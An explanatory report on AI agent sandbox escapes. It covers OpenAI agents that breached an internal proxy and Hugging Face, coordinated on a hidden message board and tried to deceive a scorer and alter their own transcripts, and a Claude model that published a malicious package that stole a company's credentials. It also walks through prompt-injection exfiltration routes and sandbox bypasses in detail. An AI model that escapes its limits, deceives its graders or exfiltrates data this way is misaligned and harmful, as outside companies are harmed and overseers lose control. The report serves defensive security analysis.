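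Most of the discussion on the board came from agents working on tasks that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These tasks made up 22% of ExploitGym (198 of 898) but 93% of the tasks discussed. Many of them may be impossible. METR cites an estimate by the benchmark's creators that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be attacked through the specified vulnerability.

OpenAI concluded that these tasks were a significant reason for agents to probe their sandboxes. It also found that agents were more likely to join the board when they had more room to reason. Both findings fit the events of May, when agents turned to Artifactory because they couldn't get a file. But the 93% may overstate the effect of difficulty. An agent that solves its task stops running soon afterward, so it has less time to find a message board and less to ask there.

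METR judges that agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn about an automated scorer that they believed would check their work. Early accounts were misleading about this motive, and in July OpenAI said the agents had been trying to obtain test solutions. METR found that within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to compute the correct flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed the scorer would check whether they had obtained the flag by the intended method. Most of the later work on the board was an attempt to deceive this scorer. Some agents also experimented with altering their own transcripts.

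OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make this check. An agent could have received full marks by submitting the flag it had computed, so the attack on Hugging Face could not have improved any agent's score.

### What the investigators could see

The figures for scale are probably reliable. METR traced a sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them, and estimates that its transcripts cover a bit over 90% of agents' activity on the board from July 7 to July 13. It also found other, smaller channels, some outside Artifactory, so the totals are more likely too low than too high.

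The investigators could say much less about how the exemption came about and why it lasted. OpenAI chose the period they studied, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the material they reviewed dates from July 7 or later. The agreed scope excluded how the behavior arose in training, how well the safeguards worked, and how OpenAI ran its own investigation. METR saw only one transcript from before the rebuild. It did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and did not try to confirm it. OpenAI is therefore the only source for the proxy's history from April to early July.

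The investigators could request data from OpenAI but could not search its systems themselves, and they had no access to the research model that drove the attack. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though METR says the removals did not affect its conclusions. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR found errors in the agents' work and could not rule out that some of it was deliberately misleading.

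METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it estimates was worth about $400,000. It also acknowledges that its wish to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting outside investigators influenced some of its decisions in drafting the report.

Forlini notes that OpenAI did not publish the agents' prompt. According to METR, the prompt clearly told agents to use only the specified vulnerability and warned that they would fail if they used another approach.

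### An isolation failure, an alignment failure or both

Horatau regards the incident as an ordinary failure of isolation. OpenAI put many supposedly separate agents behind one server with internet access, which Horatau calls "just bad design". Designers of web browsers and other modern sandboxes assume that an attacker will eventually break out, so they add further barriers to limit the damage. Horatau says OpenAI took models that were good at finding vulnerabilities, told them to be persistent, and then "acted surprised" when they used the gaps around them.

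Jason Keirstead, whom The Stack interviewed, suggests a simpler arrangement in which agents would request packages from human operators or other agents, who would put them in a read-only location. With no write access and no online server within reach, the requesting agents would have had neither the message board nor the route to the internet. This would have been slower for OpenAI, since a person or another agent would have had to handle each request.

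Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, criticised OpenAI's first statement on the incident, published in July, writing, "The apology doubles as an advertisement." The statement described models so capable that they forced their way out, and did not mention negligence or a misconfigured sandbox. The criticism fits that statement well but the August report less so, because in the report OpenAI describes the shared credential, the alert of June 27 and the failure to understand the message board.

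Others see the models as the main problem. In *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, thezvi argues that better infrastructure will not be enough if models keep improving, and that developers need to fix the training that produces such behavior. thezvi adds, "We do not know how to do that." The Stack cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had received warnings after earlier tests that its training approach could lead to such an incident.

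OpenAI concluded that the incident was a failure of alignment (whether models pursue the goals their developers intend) as much as of security, according to the news site CyberScoop. The company identified four behaviors that contributed: cheating to earn rewards, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. In an experiment after the incident, OpenAI found that models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they worked on ExploitGym with the software and instructions of its public products.

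This preliminary result suggests that the behavior depended heavily on how OpenAI had set up the agents, but it does not show that better instructions could replace isolation. A hundredfold reduction would still have left about seven of the 700 attackers, and the agents shared a message board, where one agent's discovery was soon available to all the others.

The events of May are the best evidence on this dispute, and they count against blaming either the network design alone or the models' alignment alone. In the earliest cases where the task is known, the agents that misused Artifactory were filling in a spreadsheet and looking for a protein file. Nobody had asked them to hack anything, yet the first of them attacked the proxy when it could not reach its files. Bad network design does not fully explain that choice. But those agents also created the message board, using an ordinary credential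 and ordinary write access. A well-aligned model might have done the same, since leaving a note for another agent is not obviously wrong, and the isolation between agents would still have failed.

To reach the internet, the agents had to find flaws in Artifactory that its maker did not know about. Less capable models might have had the message board without ever reaching the internet. The break-in at Hugging Face also depended on the agents' choices. Many of them recognised that they were attacking an outside company and that this was not their task, and most of them carried on.

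*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), a commentary from the US think tank FAI, takes its title from sociologist Charles Perrow's term for accidents that arise from interactions between the parts of a complex system. The term fits the proxy, because each exemption had a sensible reason and the harm came from putting all three on one server. But it fits the weeks after June 27 less well, because by then staff had seen two of the exemptions misused together and let the run continue. Responders were still patching Artifactory in the first hours of July 20. Later that day OpenAI cut off the sandboxes' access to it, and afterwards removed it from the environment.

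## Approved destinations and the network services beneath them

OpenAI ran its own package proxy and could take it offline, but most approved destinations belong to someone else, such as a code host, a package registry or the company that supplies the language model. Anyone can open an account on many of them. To reach these sites, a sandbox also relies on background services that operators seldom think about, such as DNS, which translates a site's name into a numerical address. Between September 2025 and October 2026, researchers reported ways out of Amazon, Anthropic, NVIDIA and Vercel sandboxes through approved sites or these background services. The vendors fixed some of them and said of others, at least at first, that the product was working as designed.

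### What a network filter can see

When a program in a sandbox connects to a website, it first looks up the site's numerical address in the Domain Name System (DNS), a worldwide system of name servers. The program then contacts that address and begins a handshake, a short exchange that sets up encryption. Early in the handshake, it sends the site's name, because one machine may host many sites. The name is unencrypted, so a filter can compare it with the allowlist and drop the connection if the name isn't there. Data the program sends after the handshake is encrypted.

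Tuttle (2026), in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, describes a filter of this type at Vercel, a company that hosts websites and rents out sandboxes. The filter runs on the host machine, where code inside the sandbox can't alter it, and can check both domain names and IP addresses. Domain names suit modern web services because their addresses change and may be shared by many unrelated sites. Address ranges are useful for private networks and for traffic that carries no readable name.

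Operators can easily combine name rules and address rules badly. Vercel warns that its name rules don't narrow its address rules, so an operator who allows a wide range of addresses allows every site in that range, even those not on the list of allowed names. E2B, another sandbox vendor, filters by name only for ordinary web traffic on two standard ports, and filters only by address on the others.

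The filter also relies on the name the program supplies. According to Vercel, a program can give an approved name in the handshake and a different one inside the encrypted request, and some hosting networks accept the mismatch. The filter doesn't detect the mismatch because it never decrypts ordinary approved traffic.

Even an accurate name doesn't show which account the program is using, what it is sending or why. An agent connects to github.com whether it is saving a developer's work to the developer's own account or copying the developer's passwords to a stranger's. To tell these apart, the filter would need to decrypt the traffic and have a list of the developer's accounts.

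### Sites that accept uploads from anyone

If an approved site lets anyone store data, an agent can leak whatever it can read through that site. Willison describes how this happened with Superhuman AI, an email assistant. The assistant was allowed to load images from docs.google.com, which also hosts Google Forms, and a form stores whatever is submitted to it. Hidden instructions in one email led the assistant to send the contents of dozens of other emails, some of them financial or legal, to an attacker's form. Getting an agent to follow instructions in text it was only supposed to read is called prompt injection. Superhuman treated the report as a high-priority incident and issued a fix.

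NVIDIA's NemoClaw runs an agent called OpenClaw inside a sandbox system named OpenShell. OpenShell's rules are finer than a plain allowlist because each one specifies which programs may contact a site. By default, they let the developer tools git and GitHub's command-line program contact GitHub. *Thinking Outside The Box* (Pearl, 2026) describes a test in which a user asked the agent to start a project from a GitHub repository that turned out to be malicious. The sandbox then sent a file containing the user's credentials to the attacker's repository on GitHub. Pearl wrote, "No policy was violated; the sandbox behaved exactly as configured."

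Pearl tested an early alpha version and had to make four manual changes to its setup. Three addressed gaps that NVIDIA closed in later versions. The fourth installed GitHub's command-line program, which the default rules permitted but the sandbox did not include. In a second demonstration, Pearl gave a program access to the chat service Discord, and data left through it. The GitHub test is therefore better evidence about NVIDIA's defaults, although a user who never installed GitHub's program would have been less exposed.

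NVIDIA replied that the report was outside the scope of its disclosure program, and that NemoClaw uses OpenShell to limit the impact of prompt injection. Pearl disagreed, and the test supports Pearl to the extent that the sandbox did nothing to limit the theft of the credentials inside it. But removing GitHub from the defaults would make the agent much less useful to programmers, and NVIDIA had no obvious way to allow only the harmless uses.

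Pearl goes further and argues that a fixed list of permissions will always be insufficient, because it can't take account of what an agent is trying to do. But intent is also difficult to judge. In the GitHub test, OpenClaw recognised the script as malicious only after the credentials had been taken. In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup work, and Claude sent cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic's checks for suspicious intent had nothing to flag, because the instructions came from the user. A network rule that blocked the outside address would have stopped the theft regardless of the prompt. An allowlist is therefore worth having, though it would not have helped if the prompt had named an approved site that accepts uploads.

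### The vendor's own model

Even strict policies allow a connection to the language model. One of the narrow policies Tuttle recommends allows connections to an AI provider and no other public site. But a provider's API may do more than answer prompts. Anthropic's also stores files for anyone with an account.

In October 2025, security researcher Johann Rehberger showed in Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* that a malicious document could make Claude upload a user's earlier conversation to the attacker's own Anthropic account. The upload interface accepted files of up to 30 megabytes. Claude had recently gained network access from the sandbox where it runs code for claude.ai users, and SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration* reports that this access was on by default for certain plans. The default setting was labelled "Package managers only", but its allowlist,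 which Willison reproduced, included GitHub and api.anthropic.com as well as package registries.

Rehberger reported this on October 25. Anthropic closed the report an hour later as out of scope, saying that it concerned model safety. By October 30, the company had said that such flaws were in scope and that it had made a mistake in its process. Its documentation already warned that Claude could be tricked into sending data to strangers, and advised users to watch it and stop it if it did anything unexpected. Rehberger proposed instead that the sandbox let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

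Cowork had the same weakness when Anthropic released it in January 2026. Two days later, the security firm PromptArmor demonstrated it with a folder of confidential property documents. The main demonstration used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but in a separate test the attack also worked on Opus 4.5, which is better at resisting injected instructions. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* states that Anthropic had acknowledged Rehberger's finding but not fixed it. PromptArmor also objected to Anthropic's advice that users watch for suspicious actions, because Cowork was meant for people who don't write software. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was updating Cowork's virtual machine, according to TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*.

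The eventual fix resembles Rehberger's proposal. Anthropic put a proxy inside the virtual machine that intercepts traffic to the company's API and passes only requests carrying that machine's own session token, so it rejects a key that arrived in a malicious file. Anthropic could not make this check on its servers, where a request from Cowork looks like a request from any other customer's program. An agent that gained full control of the virtual machine might be able to tamper with the proxy, whereas Vercel's filter runs outside the virtual machine. Anthropic describes the fix only for Cowork, so it is unclear whether the company closed the route in claude.ai's code tool.

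The need for this exemption depends partly on where the agent's loop runs. Anthropic originally ran Cowork's loop inside the virtual machine, so the machine had to reach the model. It later moved the loop to the user's computer and kept only code execution in the virtual machine, because any failure of the virtual machine had made the whole product unusable. In principle, code run in a sandbox doesn't need to contact a language model unless the code itself uses one.

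### Holding the keys outside

Programs identify themselves to a model's interface with a key, a string of characters that works for anyone who has a copy. If the key is stored in a file or setting inside the sandbox, every program there can read it. Tuttle points out that a thief who copies the key can keep using it long after the sandbox has shut down.

Vercel therefore keeps the key on the host. When the sandbox sends a request to a destination the operator has chosen, the filter decrypts the request, adds the key, and re-encrypts it before sending it on. The operator can restrict the key to one operation, so that generated code can submit results to a service but not read anything there. Cloudflare (2026) describes a similar design for its sandboxes. The operator can replace a key at any time, and the next request will use the new one. In Cowork, the user's credentials stay in the computer's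 password store, and for each session the virtual machine gets a weaker token that Anthropic can cancel separately.

These designs protect the keys but not necessarily the files. In the Cowork attack, the user's credentials never left the password store, but the malicious document contained the attacker's key, and Anthropic had to start checking whose key each request carried. Vercel's filter may protect both keys and files for the destinations an operator has set up, because it replaces any login details already in the part of the request where it inserts its own. The attacker's key would then be useless, provided the service doesn't accept keys in some other form.

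A program that holds keys for a sandbox also becomes part of the trusted computing base. Docker Sandboxes, a tool for running coding agents, adds developers' keys to requests that agents make through third-party "kits". Docker recorded where it could send the keys when a developer approved a kit, but it did not check the destinations again on later runs, according to SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026). A malicious update to a kit could therefore make Docker send a real key to an attacker's server without asking the developer, and the logs would not show that Docker had added the key. Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* lists Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub keys among those at risk, and SC Media reports 13 affected services. Docker fixed the flaw on November 30, 2026.

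Like Hardy's compiler, Docker's software was a confused deputy: it used the developer's authority at a destination that the kit's author had supplied.

### Name lookup in Amazon's "Sandbox" mode

Name lookup is easy to overlook because it happens before a program connects to anything. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers AgentCore Code Interpreter, which runs code that agents write. Customers choose one of three network modes. Public mode has no restrictions, VPC mode connects the code to a private network that the customer configures, and Sandbox mode is meant to isolate it. Code in Sandbox mode could look up any name on the public internet, although AWS originally advertised the mode as "complete isolation with no external access".

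A DNS lookup can carry data. If a name server doesn't know the answer, the query eventually reaches a server chosen by the domain's owner, who can read the query and decide what to reply. Code in the sandbox could therefore exchange messages with a stranger's server without opening an ordinary connection to it.

The security company BeyondTrust reported the gap on September 1, 2025. BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026) gives the sequence of responses:

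| Date | AWS's response |
|---|---|
| September 4, 2025 | Reproduced the problem |
| November 1 | Deployed a fix |
| November 17 | Said it had withdrawn the fix "due to other factors" and was working on a better one |
| December 23 | Decided against a fix and chose to change the documentation |
| April 15, 2026 | Closed the gap, a month after BeyondTrust made it public |

AWS gave the researcher a $100 gift card and rated the problem's severity at 7.5 out of 10, but it said publicly that its services were "operating as expected". It explained that name lookup was on because the sandbox needed it to reach Amazon S3, the company's file-storage service. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had independently reported the same gap in November. The timing suggests that publicity prompted AWS's reversal, although BeyondTrust gives no reason for it.

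AWS's explanation justified a smaller exemption than the one it had made, since reaching S3 requires looking up only S3's names. According to Sonrai Security's *Global S3*, the mode has allowed only those lookups since April. A sandbox can also work without a name server. E2B lets operators switch off access to name servers, and its filter then reads the name a program asks for and makes the connection itself. By default, however, E2B allows a public name server, and its documentation warns that this leaves a gap.

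The inaccurate description may have done as much harm as the gap. Unit 42 observes that customers who trusted the word "sandbox" often gave these interpreters powerful permissions that they would never have given one in Public mode. AWS's own starter toolkit encouraged this with a default role that, BeyondTrust found, could read all of a customer's S3 storage and had full access to the customer's stored passwords and keys.

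Sonrai Security tested Sandbox mode after the April fix and found that code there could still read from and write to S3 storage belonging to other organisations, as well as the customer's own. An attacker can rent such storage, so S3 is another approved site that accepts uploads from strangers. Sonrai calls this intended behaviour, not a vulnerability, and adds that Amazon can't know which storage a customer needs and that new limits might break existing work.

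AWS's *Resource management* now describes Sandbox mode more accurately, as providing only "limited external network access", and mentions S3. AWS also offers customers an automated check, *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*, that marks a custom interpreter as non-compliant if it uses Sandbox or Public mode. For complete isolation, AWS recommends VPC mode, which lets customers limit which S3 storage the code can use. But Gębala, in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, reports that in a test on April 26, 2026, VPC mode still let DNS lookups out unless the customer had added a separate DNS firewall.

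### Certificate checks in Vercel Sandbox

Vercel avoided Amazon's problem by applying the same rules to name lookups as to connections. In August 2026, Tuttle listed several openings that had defeated other sandboxes, including name servers left available and package services that agents had turned into relays. A week later, Vercel (2026) offered researchers up to $1 million in total for escaping its sandbox between August 18 and September 1.

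On October 12, the security startup AIR published details of an opening that was not on Tuttle's list. It involved digital certificates, which computers use to prove their identity to each other. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reports that an approved server, while handling a certificate sent from the sandbox, could be made to contact an outside machine and pass it information. The sandbox communicated only with the approved server, so "from the sandbox perspective, everything looked fine", said AIR's co-founder Niv Hoffman.

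Hoffman told Smalley that Vercel had asked for time because it did not yet know how to fix the problem. Vercel did not defend the behavior as intended, and it did not immediately comment. AIR found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in an attack, but could not rule it out.

The flaw is difficult to fix because another company's server makes the forbidden connection. Lampson's transitivity rule would require that server to be confined or trusted, and Vercel cannot confine it. An operator who approves a site is therefore also trusting how its servers check certificates, which few operators are likely to have considered. Hoffman said the flaw appeared to be longstanding. If so, it was probably already there in August, when Vercel was paying researchers to look for a way out.

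## Tool servers, helper programs and build steps that act on what an agent writes

In the Vercel case, the sandbox contacted only an approved server, and that server made the forbidden connection. Programs on a developer's computer can also take actions for an agent that its sandbox forbids. A code editor loads settings from the project folder, a tool server sends the email an agent has drafted, and a build system installs whatever packages a project names. These programs run outside the sandbox with more authority than the agent, and the agent can supply what they act on. In July 2026, security researchers published seven cases from popular coding tools, and most of the cases worked this way. That summer, Anthropic and OpenAI each reported that an agent had planted software for other machines to run.

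### How a file becomes a command

An agent can affect the machine outside its sandbox in four steps:

1. The agent writes something it has permission to write, such as a file in the project folder, a request to a tool server or a software package.
2. A program outside the sandbox picks it up. Some programs scan the folder, some wait for requests, and some install whatever they find under a certain name.
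3. The program acts on it with its own permissions, which are wider than the agent's.
4. The host runs a command, or a service releases data, that the sandbox would have denied to the agent.

An agent can get a program run outside its sandbox without breaking the sandbox. Python projects, for example, often keep their own copy of the Python interpreter in the project folder, and a code editor may run that copy to learn about the project's Python setup. The agent needs to be able to change the folder to do its job, and the editor runs outside the sandbox because the developer also uses it for other work. Each permission is reasonable, but together they let the agent replace the interpreter with a program of its choice, which the editor will then run.

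In *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) distinguish between what an agent can run, what it can write, and what programs on the host later do with its files. They work for Pillar Security, which sells security products for AI agents. Most sandboxes follow the rule that "inside the workspace is allowed, and outside the workspace is protected", which covers only what the agent itself runs and writes. They argue that it is a mistake to assume an agent cannot affect the host just because it can write only inside the project.

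Lampson's rule covers the programs that a confined program calls, but an agent that leaves a file in a folder hasn't called anything. Another program may read the file hours later, after the agent has finished, so a list of the programs an agent can call wouldn't include that program.

An agent may start this sequence because of a prompt injection, for example in a project's documentation or a bug report. It may also do so without an attacker, because it is trying to find a way to finish its task.

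### With whose authority a tool server acts

*Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, describes how a tool call passes through several programs. When the model requests a tool, a client library turns the request into an MCP message and sends it to a server. The server matches the message to a tool, which carries out the request.

The caller's identity usually doesn't reach the system that carries out the request. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) explains that an MCP server runs as a separate process and holds the passwords or keys for the systems it uses. A database therefore receives the request under the server's identity, with no information about which agent made it or why. If the server's password permits deletion, the database will carry out an agent's deletion request even if the user asked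 only for a summary.

The server should therefore check who is calling it, but MCP makes authorization optional. Huang and colleagues found that some servers check nothing, many check once and reuse the stored result for every later caller, and a smaller number check again when a new caller appears. Servers of the first two kinds can become confused deputies for any program that can reach them.

The researchers built an analysis tool that classified 2,846 of 6,137 servers (46.4%) as insecure because authorization was missing, or because the server stored it and reused it for other callers. Among servers for software developers, the share was 52%. The researchers separately examined 87 MCP-related projects with more than 1,000 GitHub stars and found eight with authentication flaws that could let an attacker run commands on the server.

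A later census, Kraishan's *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), gives a much lower figure. It scanned the code of 14,353 servers from the public MCP registry and found serious warning signs in 11.1%, or about 7.6% after correcting for false alarms using hand-checked samples. The two studies count different things. Most of Kraishan's serious findings were servers that accept network connections without a login. Huang and colleagues also count servers that reuse one user's authorization for others, which may do no harm if only one person's agent can connect. The 46.4% figure therefore probably overstates the danger for an operator with such a private server, but the lower figure leaves out an important risk when several agents share a server.

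A server can have too much authority even when it correctly identifies the caller. The NSA's example is the GitHub MCP server, which users gave blanket access to act for them. A malicious or compromised tool could read private repositories and publish their contents in public ones without the user knowing. Limiting access to a single repository would have prevented this.

One server can also misuse another through the model. In a demonstration that the NSA describes, researchers connected an agent to a legitimate server for WhatsApp and to a malicious server that had no access to WhatsApp. MCP clients show the model a description of each available tool, and the malicious server's description led the agent to extract the user's messages through the legitimate server. The description was harmless when the user installed the malicious server and changed after its second use, so the user had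 approved only the harmless version.

Such a change would not show up in the public registry, which does not record tool descriptions. Kraishan could compare only the general description, packages and network addresses that the registry keeps for each server. Of 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed at least one of these, and 40.6% had done so without changing their identifier. In 370 cases (4.2%), the server's address moved to a different host while its name stayed the same, and the protocol did not notify installed clients.

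Most of these changes are probably innocent, since even a rewritten description counts as a change, and companies do switch hosting providers. Servers with unannounced changes had about three times the odds of a serious finding, but this may partly reflect project size, because larger code bases also had more findings. The 370 moves are more worrying, because an operator who approved a server by name unknowingly approved whichever machine that name would point to later.

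At least one malicious server reached real users. A timeline of MCP breaches by AuthZed, a company that sells authorization software, includes a 2025 case in which a malicious package exposed the emails, internal memos and invoices that passed through a mail server for agents. A mail tool has to read mail, so the mistake was giving that permission to a malicious package, not granting too broad a permission.

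Where the server keeps its keys also affects how much an intruder gains. Trend Micro's *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials* distinguishes keys stored on the server from keys the client supplies, and describes a short-lived token from the client's protected store as the safest option in theory. The server then holds no permanent key for an intruder to copy, although it can still misuse the token while it is valid.

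Sandboxes often do not cover tool servers. IronClaw, a general-purpose agent whose developers prioritized security, runs tools in a restricted environment when it calls them directly, but Pirch and colleagues found that it doesn't when the call goes through an MCP server. The NSA advises operators to isolate every tool with the operating system's controls and to deny each server access to any files and networks it doesn't need.

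### Seven cases in coding agents

Pillar's researchers spent several months testing Cursor, an AI code editor, OpenAI's Codex, and two Google products, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. On July 20, 2026, Cohen and colleagues published seven ways across the products' boundaries:

| Product | What lay outside the restrictions | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | A Python extension that ran an interpreter from the project folder | Fixed |
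| Cursor | A Git extension that acted on repository settings | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | A hook system that ran commands from project settings | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Antigravity | An editor feature that ran tasks defined in the project | Accepted as valid, severity lowered |
| Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI | Docker's background service | Fixed, according to Pillar |
| Codex | A Git command that could run without approval | Fixed in version 0.95.0, bounty paid |
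| Antigravity | macOS features that the sandbox's rules did not block | Accepted as valid, severity lowered |

In each of the first four cases, an agent writes a file that another program then reads and acts on. The file looks like a setting but is in effect a program, because the other program carries out its contents. Developers have used such files for years to specify how to build, test and launch a project. This was less dangerous when people wrote the files and colleagues reviewed them, whereas an agent can write one during an otherwise ordinary task.

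In the Docker case, the agent sends a request instead of leaving a file. Docker runs containers through a background service with broad rights over the host. If a sandboxed agent can send commands to that service, it can use the service to do things its own sandbox forbids. Coding agents have reason to use Docker because many projects need it for building and testing.

In the Codex case, commands on a list could skip the approval step. One was a Git command that normally only displays information but could do more with certain options. Codex checked the command's name but not everything the command would do, so the exemption, though sensible for the command's usual form, was too broad because it also covered those options.

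The macOS case fits the pattern least well. Antigravity's sandbox allowed everything its rules did not block, and the rules missed some features of the operating system. Nobody had decided to trust those features or needed the agent to use them. The barrier was incomplete, and Google could repair it by adding the missing rules or, as Pillar recommends, by blocking everything by default.

Google told Pillar that both Antigravity problems were difficult to exploit, because an attacker would have to trick the user or get the user to trust a repository containing hidden instructions. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that Google did not patch them, and objects that trusting a poisoned repository is an everyday risk with these tools. The objection is fair about the repository, since developers often download and open strangers'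 projects, and an agent reads far more of the text in them than a person would. But the attack also requires the model to follow the hidden instructions, which it doesn't always do, so Google had some reason to rank these problems below those that can be exploited whatever the model does.

These were researchers' demonstrations, and the vendors' fixes and advisories are good evidence that most of the flaws were real. Pillar's wider conclusions deserve more caution because it sells a product that monitors such handoffs. Another Pillar article, *Our Week of Sandbox Escapes Had Seven Real World Examples* (Karliner, 2026), calls the OpenAI incident "the same shape at a larger scale". The exemptions were alike in that OpenAI's proxy and Cursor's extensions were both trusted programs that agents could influence. But agents had to find unknown flaws in the proxy to reach the internet, whereas Cursor's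 Python extension ran the interpreter as part of its normal operation.

OpenAI had blocked the open internet and left a narrow path for packages. This is nearly the opposite of blocking only known dangers, though Karliner also classes the incident with failures of rules that do that. Docker's background service is a closer parallel, because it too was a powerful program that the agent was allowed to contact.

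### Agents with control of the host

Some agent products give the agent so much access to the host that the sandbox hardly matters. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues, 2026) examines 12 open-source agents that search for security weaknesses in other people's systems. Most of them have two main parts: an orchestrator that calls the model and decides what to do, and a worker, usually a container, that runs the commands.

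Three of the 12 had no operating-system sandbox, so they ran their tools directly on the user's machine. Others had containers but gave part of the system access to Docker's control interface. The researchers single out two of these, CAI and PentAGI, and say this access defeats the separation by design. The part that is supposed to be inside a container can then direct the software that creates containers.

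The researchers reached the host in some form with 10 of the 12 agents, and with eight of them they could run any command on it. They kept the products' default settings except to turn on optional protections where these existed, so careless configuration does not explain the result.

The developers granted some extra privileges because tools that map a network or identify a machine's operating system need low-level network access that Docker normally blocks. But the researchers also found containers with more permissions than the work required, including some that were fully privileged for convenience.

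Seven of the products had guardrails meant to stop dangerous commands or keep the agent away from sensitive sites. The researchers could bypass all of them. The guardrails checked only the commands that the model proposed, not what the worker then did. For example, they would check a request to run a script but not the script's effects.

These results don't give a failure rate for agents in general, because security-testing agents examine machines that an adversary may control and need privileges that coding agents seldom need. The researchers found no reliable way to reach the host from two of the products, Artemis and STRIX. These two do similar work to the other products, which suggests that many of those products' privileges were unnecessary.

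Pirch and colleagues tested four more ordinary assistants, OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw, which handle files, email and other everyday work. Five of their attacks were attempts to cross from tools into protected parts of the agent or host. OpenClaw, which has no sandbox by default, failed to stop any of them. IronClaw and NemoClaw each let one through. Nanobot stopped all five, but the researchers had switched on its sandbox, which is off by default. The sandboxes therefore mostly worked as intended, but users of OpenClaw and Nanobot would have had to change the settings to get one.

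### Why a package or image is trusted by its name

A software project lists the packages it needs, usually by name and sometimes with a range of acceptable versions, and the package manager installs whatever the registry returns for each name. Installing a package may also run code from it. Container images work similarly. A tag is a readable name that points to an image, and a machine that pulls the tag gets whatever image the tag points to at that moment.

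Names are convenient because the contents behind them can change, so a developer gets the latest security fixes without editing anything. But a name does not show who wrote the contents. A stranger can claim an unregistered name, and an attacker can take over the account that owns a registered one. A cache between the registry and the user can also store the wrong contents under a name.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a hacking exercise for its model Claude Mythos 5. The exercise included an invented company's instructions for new developers to install a Python package that did not exist. Claude reasoned that the company's systems would install any package it published under that name. The prompt said that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines online, and Claude uploaded a malicious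 package under the unclaimed name to PyPI, the real public registry for Python.

The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs new Python packages to check them for malware. Claude's code ran on the scanner and sent the company's credentials to a collection point Claude had set up. Claude then used them to get into more of the company's infrastructure. Claude did not know the company existed when it uploaded the package.

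Early in the run, Claude had recognised that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then persuaded itself that the environment was simulated, partly because it did not recognise the genuine authorities that had issued the sites' security certificates. When scanners began installing the package, Claude assumed the scanners were part of the exercise.

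Anthropic believes that the scanner treated packages from PyPI as safe to install. If so, the company had exempted the material that the scanner was supposed to examine. A malware scanner that runs unknown packages needs more isolation than most machines, yet this one held, or could reach, credentials for other systems. Pasquini and colleagues recommend that such a machine hold no secrets. The scanner would then still have run Claude's code, but there would have been no credentials for it to steal.

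PyPI's automated security system removed the package. Anthropic found the incident only in late July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. It notified the three organisations affected by this and two other incidents, and the two it could reach had not detected the activity.

From July 9, during the Hugging Face incident, an agent at OpenAI exploited a flaw in how Artifactory stored container images. According to OpenAI, the Artifactory server fetched an image that agents had prepared on an outside service and saved it under the name of a trusted image from CyberGym, another set of hacking tasks. Later requests for the CyberGym image could have returned the agents' version.

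The agent was trying to get the target machine in its own test to start from the substituted image, which would have let it run commands on the target and complete its task. OpenAI confirmed that the substitution in the cache had worked but found no evidence that any other workload had fetched or run the image. If another test had started from that image, the test's infrastructure would have run the agent's code automatically.

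The cache was harder to attack than PyPI in one respect, because the agent first had to defeat the server's software. PyPI worked normally, and Claude only had to open an account. A package proxy that stores approved copies can protect users against newly published malware, but it also adds a place where a package's contents can change while its name stays the same.

Other parts of the same incident depended on programs that processed agents' uploads. On July 13, Artifactory ran code from a Ruby package that agents had prepared, because it processed the package's contents before checking that they were safe. The agents got into Hugging Face through its production workers, which had to open datasets that users uploaded. Agents also changed one of Hugging Face's private code repositories and proposed the change for review. The company's automated build system ran their code at once, before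 someone closed the proposal without accepting it. Requiring a person to approve changes before release does not protect a build system that runs them before approval.

A weakness in one build machine can put thousands of applications at risk, as happened at Smithery, a company that hosts MCP servers. Smithery built users' server code into container images on its own computers, following instructions the users had written. The security company GitGuardian found that these instructions could expose files on the build machine. SC Media reports that GitGuardian's researchers obtained a token that gave them control of more than 3,000 hosted applications, most of them MCP servers. GitGuardian informed Smithery on June 13, 2025, and Smithery replaced the token and fixed the flaw within two days. AuthZed lists the case as a breach, but SC Media found no sign that anyone had used the flaw maliciously.

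Even if a customer had read the code of a server on Smithery and found it harmless, an attacker could still have taken over the running server with a token obtained through the build instructions of an unrelated server.

### What signatures, provenance records and reproducible builds prove

Several checks can verify a file's contents instead of trusting its name. They rely on a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file. In practice, any change to the file will produce a different hash. A project can record the hash of a version that someone has reviewed and refuse any other file, which is called pinning. Pinning would have exposed the substituted CyberGym image, provided the agents could not also change the recorded hash. But it guarantees only that the contents haven't changed, not that they are safe, and it blocks security fixes until someone updates the recorded hash.

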